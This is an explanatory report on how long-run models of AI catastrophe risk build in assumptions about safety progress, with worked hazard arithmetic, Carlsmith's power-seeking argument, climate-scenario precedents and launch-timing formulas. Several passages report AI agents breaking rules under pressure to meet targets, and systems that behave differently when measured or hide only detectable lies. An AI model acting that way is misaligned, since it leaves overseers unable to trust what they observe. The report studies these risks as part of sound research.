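# Assumptions about safety progress in long-run models of AI risk, and how to test them

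## What it means for a risk model to assume that safety improves

A long-run model of AI risk calculates how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe over years, decades or the whole future. Economists, philosophers and forecasters build such models to compare policies on whether to slow AI development, how long a pause should last, and how much to spend on AI safety research. Their definitions of catastrophe differ. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts an irreversible loss of human control over AI, while other authors count human extinction or a comparably complete loss.

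Whatever catastrophe a model covers, the modeller has to decide how dangerous AI will be in the future compared with now. Modellers often use a single number for this, the rate at which the risk declines, and defend it in a sentence or two. Over a long horizon, that rate can matter more than today's level of risk.

### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate added up over a period is the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of surviving the period is e^(-H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 - e^(-0.12), or about 11 percent. This is lower than the 12 percent that plain addition would give because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once, so each month's hazard applies only if the world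 survived the earlier months.

A hazard rate can therefore exceed one, unlike a probability. Gan's illustrative scenario ends with a hazard of 1.2 a month. If that rate held for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent.

### Launch risk, state risk and transition risk

Unlike dangers that accumulate over time, launch risk is a one-off probability of catastrophe when somebody deploys a very powerful AI system. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the launch to bypass surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but can expect many more years if the surgery succeeds.

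State risk builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology. For example, a model already in use might act against its developers' intentions, and each further month of use gives it another chance to do so. Transition risk, which Gan calls "step hazard", comes from moving to a new level of technology, such as when a laboratory trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the distinction to Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*.

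The three respond differently to speed, as some invented numbers show. If state risk is 0.01 a year, ten years add 0.1 to the cumulative hazard and twenty years add 0.2. If each new generation of models carries a transition risk of 0.01, ten generations add 0.1, whether they take ten years or twenty. A launch with a 20 percent chance of disaster adds about 0.22 whenever it happens, because it multiplies the chance of survival by 0.8.

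The term "transition risk" does not have a settled meaning. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an internal paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, uses it for a hazard concentrated at a single moment, which this report calls launch risk. Readers who see the term in a model should check whether it refers to a danger that arises once or with every advance.

"Safety improves" can mean several things. In Bostrom's model, the launch risk falls while the world waits, but people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. Gan lets a growing stock of safety knowledge reduce state and step hazard by the same factor, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) does the same. In the 2026 paper, a month of research reduces the hazard in every later month and from every later model.

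### Why long-run survival needs a falling hazard

If the hazard stays at 1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard over a century is 1, and the chance of survival is e^(-1), or 37 percent. Over a thousand years the chance of survival is about one in 22,000, and in the limit it is zero. A smaller constant hazard only delays this decline. At a tenth of the rate, the chance of survival takes ten times as long to fall to any given level.

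If the hazard starts at the same 1 percent a year but halves at regular intervals, the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. It equals h × D / ln 2, where h is the starting yearly hazard, D is the halving time in years, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Halving every 50 years gives a total of 0.72, so 49 percent of such worlds survive for ever. Halving every 20 years gives 0.29, and 75 percent survive for ever. All these worlds start with the same hazard as the constant-hazard case, in which none survive for ever, so the difference in survival comes entirely from the assumed rate of improvement.

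The table adds two less comfortable paths. All five start at 1 percent a year, or very close to it.

| Path of the hazard rate | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 percent | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Falls as 1/(100 + t), with t in years | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| Halves every 50 years | 58% | 49% | 49% |
| Halves every 20 years | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| Halves every 20 years, towards a floor of 0.01 percent | 75% | 68% | 0 |

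On the second path, the hazard falls towards zero, but too slowly for long-run survival. The cumulative hazard grows logarithmically, without limit, so the chance of surviving t years, 100/(100 + t), approaches zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state the general condition that long-run survival has a positive probability if and only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. A hazard that falls in proportion to 1/t² meets this condition, but one that falls in proportion to 1/t does not.

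The floor in the last row makes almost no difference to survival over the first century, which is 75 percent with the floor and 76 percent without it. It would be hard to distinguish the two paths using data from that century. But the floor determines whether the chance of survival falls to zero in the long run. A modeller who reports survival to 2100 can therefore ignore it, while one who reports the expected value of the whole future is in effect making a claim about the very distant behaviour of a curve that nobody has observed.

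The same arithmetic applies to repeated launches or transitions. If civilisation keeps taking steps that each carry the same risk, however small, the risks add up without limit. To keep the total bounded, either the risk per step must fall quickly enough or the steps must stop.

The chance of surviving forever also depends on when the hazard starts to fall. If the hazard stays at 1 percent for fifty years before it begins to halve every 20 years, that chance drops from 75 percent to 45 percent.

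People who think present risk is high and still hope for a long future must therefore assume that risk will fall. The temporary period of unusually high risk, followed by safety, is usually called the "time of perils". Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace the idea to Carl Sagan and cite Derek Parfit and Toby Ord on what it implies for the long-term future. Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, pictured humanity edging along a narrow ledge above a drop. According to the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman expects the period to last only a few centuries, because wealth and technology will bring the risk down to very low levels.

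If the risk is 1 percent a year for three centuries, the chance of surviving to the safe period is only about 5 percent. The hypothesis also needs an argument for why the risk should fall, and the philosopher David Thorstad has complained that its defenders mostly assert that it will.

### Three claims inside the word "exogenous"

Economists call a quantity exogenous when a model takes it from outside and endogenous when the model derives it from something else. Calling safety exogenous conflates three claims.

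The assumption that safety improves can involve three claims. The first is that the progress is unexplained, meaning the model contains a rate of improvement but no account of where it comes from. The second is that the progress is unaffected by the decision under study, so the improvement is the same whichever option the decision-maker picks. The third is that the progress is unprompted and would happen even if nobody tried to make AI safer. Each claim can be true when the other two are false.

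Safety progress in Bostrom's model is unexplained, but it is neither unprompted nor unaffected by the decision. Bostrom supplies the rates at which launch risk falls without deriving them, though he attributes the fall to safety work. In the version with several phases, progress is moderate before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, very rapid for some weeks or months once researchers have the real system to study, and slower later. A decision-maker who chooses when to pause therefore also chooses how long to spend in each phase, which affects how much progress is made. This is why Bostrom sometimes recommends hurrying towards AGI and then waiting before deployment.

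Safety progress can be unaffected by one person's choice even when a model explains it. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reports on conversations with researchers who were fairly optimistic about AI. One of them, Adam Gleave, described a feeling in the field that hundreds of times more people will naturally be working on the problem once it is nearer. A model could express this as an equation in which the number of safety researchers rises with the visible danger and the hazard falls with their work. The equation would attribute all the progress to people's efforts, but one person's decision to start a career in AI safety would still leave that progress practically unchanged.

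Safety progress can be unprompted and still have a cause within the risk model. Suppose that customers pay for AI models that follow instructions reliably, that each generation does so better than the last, and that fewer misread instructions mean a lower hazard. The hazard then falls even though nobody is trying to prevent a catastrophe. If the modeller makes the hazard a decreasing function of capability, the risk model includes the cause of this progress, and halting capability research ends the progress.

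The term "exogenous safety progress" is best kept for a fall in risk that a model assumes without explaining, and that no choice inside the model can speed up, slow down or stop. The model's equation cannot show whether, in the real world, this progress depends on people working to bring it about. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that risk will fall whatever people do just because the model takes the fall as given. For example, a forecast's trend may already include the effect of a safety team's work, in which case the forecast is not evidence that the team is unnecessary.

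Climate economics has a well-documented example of an assumption about progress. Many energy models include an "autonomous energy efficiency improvement", the yearly rate at which energy use per unit of output falls while energy prices stay constant. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's mitigation volume (*Working Group III*) found that modellers used values from 0.4 to 1.5 percent a year. Over a century, the low value reduces energy use per unit of output to about two thirds of its starting level, and the high value reduces it to below a quarter. The volume reports that long-term projections differ greatly as a result, and quotes two economists who found little in the literature to support any specific value.

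The word "autonomous" was misleading. In its special report on emissions scenarios, the IPCC describes the coefficient as a common label for "everything else", meaning whatever is not an effect of prices. Some analysts argued for 2 percent a year or more because they expected the Kyoto Protocol, an international treaty to cut emissions, to speed the spread of efficient methods, so their supposedly autonomous rate included the expected effects of a treaty.

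### How AI could become safer

A model's rate of safety progress represents the effects of what people and firms do. Safety improves through five main routes: by-products of capability work, commercial incentive, learning from accidents, regulation and dedicated research. A useful test of whether a route counts as deliberate intervention is whether the activity would continue if nobody cared about catastrophe.

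By-products of capability work survive that test because the work would go on regardless, but they may not reliably improve safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that no law establishes whether alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) becomes easier or harder as models grow. Earlier studies found that larger models were more likely to flatter users and easier to corrupt with poisoned training data. The paper's own result is more encouraging. For a family of text classifiers under adversarial attack, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of robustness grew as model size to the power 0.60, more slowly than the computation needed for the original training. A model ten times larger would thus need about four times the defensive computation. Defence therefore needs less computation relative to training as models grow, but someone still has to provide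 it, so even this result does not show that safety improves as a by-product.

Direct comparisons of small and large models give conflicting results. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested whether AI agents break rules under pressure to meet a performance target. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the smaller model behaved safely and the larger one did not in 12.5 percent of all cases compared. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe and the smaller one unsafe in 16.2 percent of all cases, and the reverse happened in only 1.2 percent. These results cover only two families, and the developers may have changed more than size between the models. Still, they make it harder to justify modelling safety as a simple function of scale.

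Firms also have a commercial incentive to improve safety, even if they are not concerned about catastrophe, because they lose customers when their products misbehave. Gleave expected that many profitable uses of AI would require solving some safety problems. The strength of the incentive depends on who bears the harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it does not collect the full benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that incentives weaken when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or when they fall on third parties. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds a similar gap in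 safety research, which is expensive at the start and also benefits competitors. Catastrophe is close to the worst case on all these counts. A modeller who applies a trend in the faults that customers notice to catastrophic risk is assuming that firms have equally strong incentives to reduce both.

Rohin Shah, another of Bergal's interviewees, mainly hoped that developers would learn from accidents. He argued that if AI develops gradually, systems will probably fail in survivable ways before they fail in fatal ones, and developers will correct the cause. Bergal identified the crux as whether they will. Her impression was that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a more pessimistic group, expected people to patch around a fault and redeploy. As Ord told Fitch, trial and error also requires another chance, and an existential catastrophe leaves none. Accidents can therefore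 lower the hazard only from dangers that first appear in a smaller form. Safety progress of this kind is partly deliberate. A firm that fixes a fault to keep its customers would do so anyway, whereas a public body that investigates near misses exists for the sake of safety.

Regulation and dedicated research are fully deliberate interventions, because people undertake them to reduce harm. Regulation can also strengthen the other routes, for instance by making firms liable for damage or obliging them to report accidents. Dedicated research adds methods for aligning, inspecting and testing models. Even so, the line between these interventions and by-products is blurred. Gan assumes that, at a laboratory's usual allocation, half of the growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power, and gives as an example what the laboratory learns from studying models already in use. That half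 still requires staff to study the models.

The list leaves out economic growth because growth improves safety only through other measures. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a richer society chooses to give up more consumption for safety, but it still has to act on that choice through rules, research or some other measure. A model may show only rising income and falling hazard, even though its explanation depends on deliberate action at every step.

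## Finding the safety assumption in a published projection

Modellers seldom state how fast they expect safety to improve. The assumption may be a declining curve, part of a conditional probability, or something survey respondents assumed without being asked about it. A reader can usually find it by asking four questions about the projection.

### Four questions to ask

In a model with equations, the safety assumption is in whatever makes the hazard fall, such as the calendar date, income, a stock of research or a policy. If the hazard depends directly on the date, safety progress is exogenous. In a prose argument, any safety assumption will be among the reasons given for putting a probability below 100 percent. For example, "Researchers will have had decades to work on it" assumes safety progress, but "The problem may turn out to be easy" does not, because it could be true even if nobody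 did any more work.

A reader can find the safety assumption by setting research spending, regulation or the number of safety researchers to zero and checking whether the hazard still falls. If it does, the model includes safety progress that requires no effort. Some models have no variable for safety effort, so effort cannot affect the hazard in them. In others, only some of the progress depends on effort. In Gan's model, for example, cutting the computing power reserved for safety research to zero would slow the improvement but not stop it.

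A reader can test for a safety assumption by holding AI capabilities fixed and checking whether the risk falls as time passes. In Bostrom's timing model, it does. If a model has only state risk and no safety progress, a pause at the current level of technology just prolongs the exposure.

For a single-number estimate, the hardest question to answer is whether the stated probability already includes an expected response. A 5 percent chance of catastrophe may mean that the danger is slight, or that it is severe and the forecaster expects people to deal with it. A government can reasonably do little in the first case, but if the figure assumes a vigorous response, a government that does little because the figure is low will make the risk higher than 5 percent.

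### Building the no-progress baseline

After finding the assumption, the reader can run the model without it. Suppose that the hazard rate after t years is

h(t) = h₀ × e^((c − s)t),

where h₀ is today's hazard rate, c is the rate at which growing capabilities raise it, and s is the rate at which safety progress lowers it. Take invented values of 0.2 percent a year for h₀, 5 percent a year for c and 8 percent a year for s. The hazard then falls by about 3 percent a year.

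| Run over 50 years | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Projection as published (s = 8 percent) | 0.05 | 5% |
| Hazard rate held at today's level (s = 5 percent) | 0.10 | 10% |
| Safety knowledge held at today's level (s = 0) | 0.45 | 36% |

The last row is the no-progress baseline, because in that run developers apply today's safety methods to more capable future systems. The middle row assumes safety progress, even though its hazard rate stays at today's level. Capabilities are still growing in that run, so the hazard rate can stay constant only if safety improves enough to cancel the added danger.

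The modeller should report both probabilities, 5 and 36 percent, along with the share of the cumulative hazard that the assumed progress removes, which is 88 percent here. The share is useful because when probabilities are near 100 percent, even a large change in hazard barely changes them.

If a model holds safety *effort* constant, the same number of researchers will presumably still learn something over another twenty years, so safety will improve. The modeller also has to say whether people in the baseline can still refuse to deploy a dangerous system. Refusal lowers the hazard without any advance in safety methods, so a baseline that rules it out will look much worse than one that allows it.

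Some models contain only a net rate of decline, with no separate terms for capability and safety. Setting that rate to zero reproduces only the middle row of the table. To reproduce the last row, a reader needs an outside estimate of how quickly the danger would grow.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Many published estimates have no hazard curve. For example, the Open Philanthropy report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems with faulty objectives permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Its argument concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by holding power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true.

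| Premise, shortened | Probability | Future safety work or response included |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | None stated |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | None stated |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Research before the systems exist; testing, regulation and liability |
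| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Reactions to earlier failures; efforts to avoid large ones |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | Correction after the damage |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None stated |

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

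Carlsmith accounts for future safety research in a parenthesis under premise 3. He expected it to be very difficult to build a fully aligned system with methods like those of 2021, but added that "50 years is a long time to make progress". The 60 percent chance that the premise is false therefore covers several possibilities, which Carlsmith did not estimate separately. Alignment may never have been especially hard, researchers may solve it in time, or the threat of regulation and liability may make it unattractive to deploy systems that might be misaligned.

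By premise 4, Carlsmith makes the expected response explicit. He expected a good number of "warning shots", early failures in systems weak enough for people to correct. AI could then do a trillion dollars of damage only if the world had responded inadequately. At premise 5, he allowed that humanity might still respond effectively even after damage on that scale. He also expected a future world to have better ways to detect and contain misbehaving systems, including some that use AI.

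A reader can calculate an upper bound on the effect of these expectations without making any new judgements. Setting premises 3, 4 and 5 to 100 percent and leaving the others alone gives 49 percent, so a no-progress version of Carlsmith's estimate must be between 5 and 49 percent. It is probably well below 49 percent, because some of his doubt about these premises is unrelated to any response. For example, the systems might have goals too short-term to lead them to do much damage.

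Going further requires guesses, so suppose that without any new safety work or response, the three premises would have probabilities of 70, 80 and 60 percent. The chance of catastrophe would then be about 17 percent, more than three times Carlsmith's figure. Changing one premise at a time gives 9 percent for premise 3, 6 percent for premise 4, and 8 percent for premise 5. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, changing all three adds more than 11 percentage points, while the three separate increases add up to less than 8. Someone who tests one premise at a time will therefore underestimate how much expected safety work lowers the final estimate.

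Participants at a workshop on Carlsmith's argument raised a further difficulty with premise 4, since anyone estimating it has to average over very different worlds. In some, people already use well-behaved AI for defence. In others, warning shots have led to a strong reaction, or a dangerous system appears too suddenly for any reaction. The participants also asked whether spending on defence counts towards the trillion dollars. If it does, a strong response could make premise 4 more likely to be true while making catastrophe less likely.

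### Adding dates to Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's argument has an end date but does not represent the order of events before then. A modeller with a background in health economics added that order in an entry to an Open Philanthropy essay competition. The resulting model runs thousands of simulations, each of which ends with whichever of three outcomes comes first: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a complete solution to the alignment problem, or an unrelated catastrophe. The modeller took the probabilities and dates from their own 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk.

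The modeller multiplied the survey's probabilities together, using Carlsmith's method, and got a 9.8 percent chance of an out-of-control AI catastrophe. Adding the dates lowered it to 6.7 percent. The 9.8 percent figure differs from Carlsmith's own 5 percent because the modeller used the survey's answers and assumed that advanced AI would arrive before 2070.

The change came from the spread in respondents' dates. The median date was between 2054 and 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment, so a model that used only the medians would always put alignment a few years after catastrophe. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to come before catastrophe, so alignment sometimes came first when the simulation drew dates from all the answers.

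Better safety accounts for only part of the fall of 3.1 percentage points. The modeller noted that quite a lot of the probability had moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian government. If one of these comes first, the model no longer counts an AI catastrophe, even though nobody has made AI safer. To measure the effect of alignment alone, a reader would have to rerun the simulation without those disasters.

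The model has no variable for safety effort. It uses the survey to draw a date for solving alignment, regardless of how many people are working on the problem. In the model, delaying the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe. This result is not independent evidence for delay, because it follows from the assumption that solutions arrive with time. The modeller acknowledged that money or expertise, rather than time, might be the real constraint.

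The model may also count some safety progress twice. The modeller meant the alignment step in Carlsmith's chain to cover only the case where alignment is so easy that it needs no work, and the separate race to cover solutions that need work. But if respondents' probabilities already allowed for future research, the race counts that research a second time, and the fall to 6.7 percent is too large.

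### What survey questions leave unstated

The same ambiguity affects any survey that asks only for the probability of catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's competition asked how likely humanity was to suffer an existential catastrophe through loss of control over an artificial general intelligence, given that somebody develops one by 2070. The question did not mention safety work. A respondent predicting what will actually happen has to account for the safety work they expect, but another might read the question as asking how dangerous the technology is in itself.

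Suppose two people agree that the risk from AI would be 30 percent if no more safety work took place. One expects future work to remove two thirds of that risk and so estimates 10 percent. The other expects the work to achieve nothing and estimates 30 percent. They disagree about what research and institutions will achieve, but a reader who sees only their estimates could think they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

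Something like this may have affected a forecasting exercise with AI safety specialists and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The two groups still disagreed about the risk after discussing it, even though they agreed on many quantitative predictions about AI. A team that built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument attributed this partly to the superforecasters' general distrust of abstract arguments. Different expectations about how society would respond could also explain the disagreement, and a single question about the overall risk cannot distinguish the two explanations.

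How a modeller interprets unanswered survey questions can also introduce a safety assumption. In the 2022 survey behind the race model, some respondents gave no date for solving alignment. Partly because of their written comments, the modeller took this to mean they thought it was impossible, and made alignment impossible in the corresponding simulations. Treating the blanks as "don't know" would have given alignment more chances to arrive first.

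A better survey would ask each respondent for three probabilities, the first given the safety effort they expect, the second given that effort stays at its present yearly level, and the third given that developers use only today's safety methods. The gap between the first and third answers is the respondent's estimate of what future safety work contributes. The second answer separates the effect of continuing existing work from the effect of expanding it.

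### The precedent in climate modelling

Climate researchers argued publicly about a similar assumption in 2008. The IPCC used reference scenarios to project emissions in a world without climate policy. Policymakers then looked at how much further emissions would have to fall to reach a given target. In *Dangerous assumptions*, Pielke, Wigley and Green (2008) objected that the reference scenarios already included most of the necessary improvement.

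They calculated emissions by multiplying population, economic output per person, energy used per unit of output, and carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy. They let population and output grow as the scenarios specified but held the last two factors, which depend on technology, at their 1990 levels. They then worked out how far cumulative emissions to 2100 would have to fall to stabilise carbon dioxide at about 500 parts per million.

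For the median reference scenario, the required reduction was 2,011 billion tonnes of carbon. The scenario assumed that 77 percent of this would happen spontaneously, leaving 23 percent for climate policy. Across the scenarios, the spontaneous share ranged from 57 to 96 percent. Pielke and colleagues thought that assuming so much spontaneous reduction diverted attention from policies to stimulate innovation. They also pointed out that energy use per unit of output and carbon per unit of energy had both risen in recent years, when most of the scenarios projected that they would fall.

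Nature Digest's *「危険な想定」の要約* (2008), a Japanese summary of the article, appeared with translations of five letters in reply. Vaclav Smil, an energy researcher, thought the situation was even worse than the article suggested and dismissed long-range energy forecasts as fairy tales. Christopher Field of the Carnegie Institution replied that the assumption was neither hidden nor unreasonable, because energy use per unit of output had fallen steadily for decades before 2000. But he agreed that the recent reversal mattered and that new technology would need much more investment.

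Edenhofer, Hare and colleagues (2008) gave the strongest defence of the scenarios in *Climate policies will stimulate technology development*, where they considered frozen technology extremely unlikely. Energy use per unit of output had fallen by 1.1 percent a year over the previous three decades, faster than the 0.6 percent a year that three quarters of the scenarios assumed, and faster progress had made up for earlier slowdowns. This record is a good reason to expect progress, but it does not refute the accounting, because a scenario can assume a realistic rate of improvement and still give policymakers too little idea of how much depends on it.

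Joseph Romm of the Center for American Progress questioned the word "spontaneous". The reference scenarios excluded climate policies as such, but some included policies for energy efficiency and cleaner energy, so governments were responsible for part of the supposedly automatic progress. The economists Richard Richels, Richard Tol and Gary Yohe agreed that an optimistic baseline makes climate policy look too cheap, but they were more concerned that century-long scenarios ignored learning. They proposed repeating the analysis every five to ten years, which would also help to separate underlying trends from the effects of policy.

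AI modellers can use the same kind of accounting, but they lack much of what made this argument productive. Edenhofer and colleagues could cite thirty years of measurements, while nobody has a comparable record of the hazard rate of an AI catastrophe. The four factors in the emissions calculation multiply to total emissions by definition, whereas splitting AI risk into capability and safety is a modelling choice that others can dispute.

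Revising the analysis every few years is less reassuring for AI too, since an irreversible catastrophe could happen between revisions. The evidence may also mislead, because AI systems, unlike carbon dioxide, could behave differently when people measure them. Carlsmith warned that more capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would detect. Warning shots could then become rarer even if the underlying problem remained, and a modeller might record the decline as safety progress.

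### Why the baseline is not a forecast

The opposite mistake has also occurred in climate research, where one high-emissions scenario, RCP8.5, came to be treated as the world's likely future without further action. According to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, the scenario's creators had placed it at the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy and had attached no likelihood to it. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy but still allowed technology to change, and a baseline that held technology fixed would be an even poorer forecast.

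By 2026 the highest projected emissions had become implausible. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, attribute this to the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. RCP8.5 led to about 1.7°C more warming by 2100 than a new scenario that continues current policies, but this difference probably overstates the effect of action taken since RCP8.5 appeared. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, compared the new scenario with the average of the older no-policy scenarios and found a difference of only about 0.7°C. They regard the smaller figure as a more defensible estimate of real progress, while stressing that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

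The choice of baseline therefore more than doubled the apparent achievement. An AI modeller who compares a projection with an extreme no-progress run could exaggerate the value of safety work in the same way. Hausfather and his co-authors add that technology is "not exogenous". Solar power became cheap because of research at Bell Labs and the US Department of Energy, subsidies in Germany and Japan, and large Chinese investments.

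The climate modellers have since dropped scenarios without climate policy, as *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) explains. One of the new scenarios keeps the policies in force in 2025, and in others governments strengthen or weaken them. The current-policy scenario is a benchmark, and its designers warn against treating it as the most likely future.

People would also respond to danger from AI. Carlsmith observes that if engineers could not build reliable aircraft, people would usually not fly, rather than crash constantly. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and most countries have avoided human cloning. A run leaves out this response if developers keep deploying increasingly capable systems with the safety methods of 2026 despite repeated failures.

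A response may still be too weak or aimed at the wrong thing. Carlsmith notes that if developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. He also points to climate change, where emissions kept rising even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and reached a consensus in the 1980s. A modeller who expects a response should therefore simulate it in a separate run alongside the no-progress baseline, and specify what triggers it, how long it takes, and how much of the hazard it removes.

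## Letting safety improve with the calendar

The simplest way to include safety progress in a model is to let launch risk fall with the date. The modeller then needs a starting risk, a rate of decline and an estimate of what people lose by waiting. Without that loss, a later launch would always be better. Modellers who use this method differ over the size of the loss and the shape of the decline, and either difference can move the best date by decades.

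### Extinction risk as the cost of waiting

Bostrom's survey of earlier work includes a minimalist model that Binder published in 2021. In this model, humanity faces a background hazard from causes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics until somebody launches a superintelligent system. The launch either ends those dangers for good or causes extinction. The planner cares only about the probability that humanity survives both the wait and the launch.

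Each year of waiting raises the chance that the launch will succeed but adds another year of background hazard. The best launch date is when safety, measured as the chance of success, is improving at a proportional rate equal to the background hazard. If a year's wait halves launch risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of success rises only from 98 to 99 percent, a proportional gain of about 1 percent. A planner should wait that year only if the background hazard is below about 1 percent a year.

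If launch risk falls at a constant proportional rate r, and the background hazard is h, the planner should launch once the risk has fallen to

h / (h + r).

Suppose launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. The planner should launch when the risk reaches about 0.9 percent, which takes 38 years. A government that fears destruction by a rival might put its own hazard at 1 percent a year, so it would launch after 17 years, at a risk of 9 percent. Publishing a new safety technique could therefore make humanity less safe. If the technique cut launch risk from 12 percent to 5 percent, the government would launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait.

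Without safety progress, r is zero and the formula gives 100 percent, so the planner should launch immediately unless failure is certain. This is because a constant background hazard leaves no chance of surviving forever, so launching with any chance of success is better than waiting. In a model that only projects risk, removing the assumed progress makes the future look more dangerous, while in a timing model it also removes the only reason to wait.

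### A straight-line decline

A student project from 2022 instead assumed that risk falls linearly. Its author guessed that a superintelligence launched that year would carry a 50 percent risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would remove one percentage point, so the problem would take fifty years to solve. The author expected researchers to solve the easier problems first, which would slow progress, but thought that growth in the number of researchers would make up for this, along with their work becoming more relevant as the dangerous systems came closer.

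The author put the combined risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change at about 0.003 percent a year, some 300 times smaller than the yearly gain in AI safety. On these figures, delay is clearly worthwhile. The author was less sure after considering other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, which together might be about as dangerous as AI this century.

One reader doubted that getting from 50 percent to 49 would take as long as getting from 2 percent to 1, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. The author conceded that diminishing returns might matter more than the project had assumed. The project also argued that progress would be linear on average even if actual progress was not, but any curve has an average slope, so this does not justify assuming linear progress.

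The reader's objection is a good one, because if risk falls in a straight line to zero over 50 years, research removes 2 percent of the remaining risk in the first year and half of it in the forty-ninth. Researchers would have to get much better at removing the remaining risk while the remaining problems were presumably getting harder.

The choice of shape also greatly changes the best date. With a background hazard of 0.003 percent a year, Binder's rule applied to the straight line gives a wait of fifty years, until the risk reaches zero. If the risk instead falls by 2 percent of its current level each year, it also loses one percentage point in the first year, but the same rule gives a wait of about 290 years because the last fractions of a percentage point take so long to remove. After five years, the risk would be 45.0 percent on the straight line and 45.2 percent on the curve, so a modeller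 could hardly tell from early experience which one to use.

### Ordinary death as the cost of waiting

Bostrom assumes a constant proportional decline but counts a different harm from waiting. His model maximises the expected remaining life-years of people who are already alive. It gives no weight to future generations, so extinction is bad only because it ends existing lives. The main harm from waiting is that people who might have lived much longer after a successful launch die of ordinary causes before it happens.

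The average person alive today has about 40 years left, so Bostrom sets the yearly death rate before launch, m₀, at 1/40. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate, m₁, is 1/1400 a year, or another 1,400 years of life on average.

If p₀ is the risk of launching today and safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, the risk of launching after t years is

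p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g).

The logarithm converts a yearly percentage into a continuous rate. Progress of 10 percent a year, for instance, gives r = 0.105. A person's expected remaining years are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is how long the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the product of the chance that the person is alive at the launch, the chance that the launch succeeds, and the 1,400 years that follow.

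To find the best date, consider postponing the launch by a moment. The fall in risk adds expected life-years at a rate of rp/m₁, and people who are alive also gain the time they spend waiting, at a rate of 1. Against this, people die at the rate m₀, and each death forfeits (1 − p)/m₁ expected years. The gains and the loss are equal when

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

This is the highest risk at which it makes sense to launch. If today's risk is already lower, the best delay is zero. Otherwise, the time needed to reach it is

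t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

The table applies these formulas to a starting risk of 50 percent.

| Yearly safety progress (g) | Best delay | Risk at launch | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 700 |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 774 |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 1,059 |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 1,231 |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1,330 |

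If m₁ is small enough to ignore, the risk at launch becomes m₀/(m₀ + r). This is Binder's rule with the death rate of individuals in place of the extinction rate of humanity. With progress of 10 percent a year, Binder's rule gave a wait of 38 years, while Bostrom's gives 9.4. The assumption about safety is the same in both cases, and nearly all of the difference comes from using a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent instead of a yearly extinction rate of 0.1 percent.

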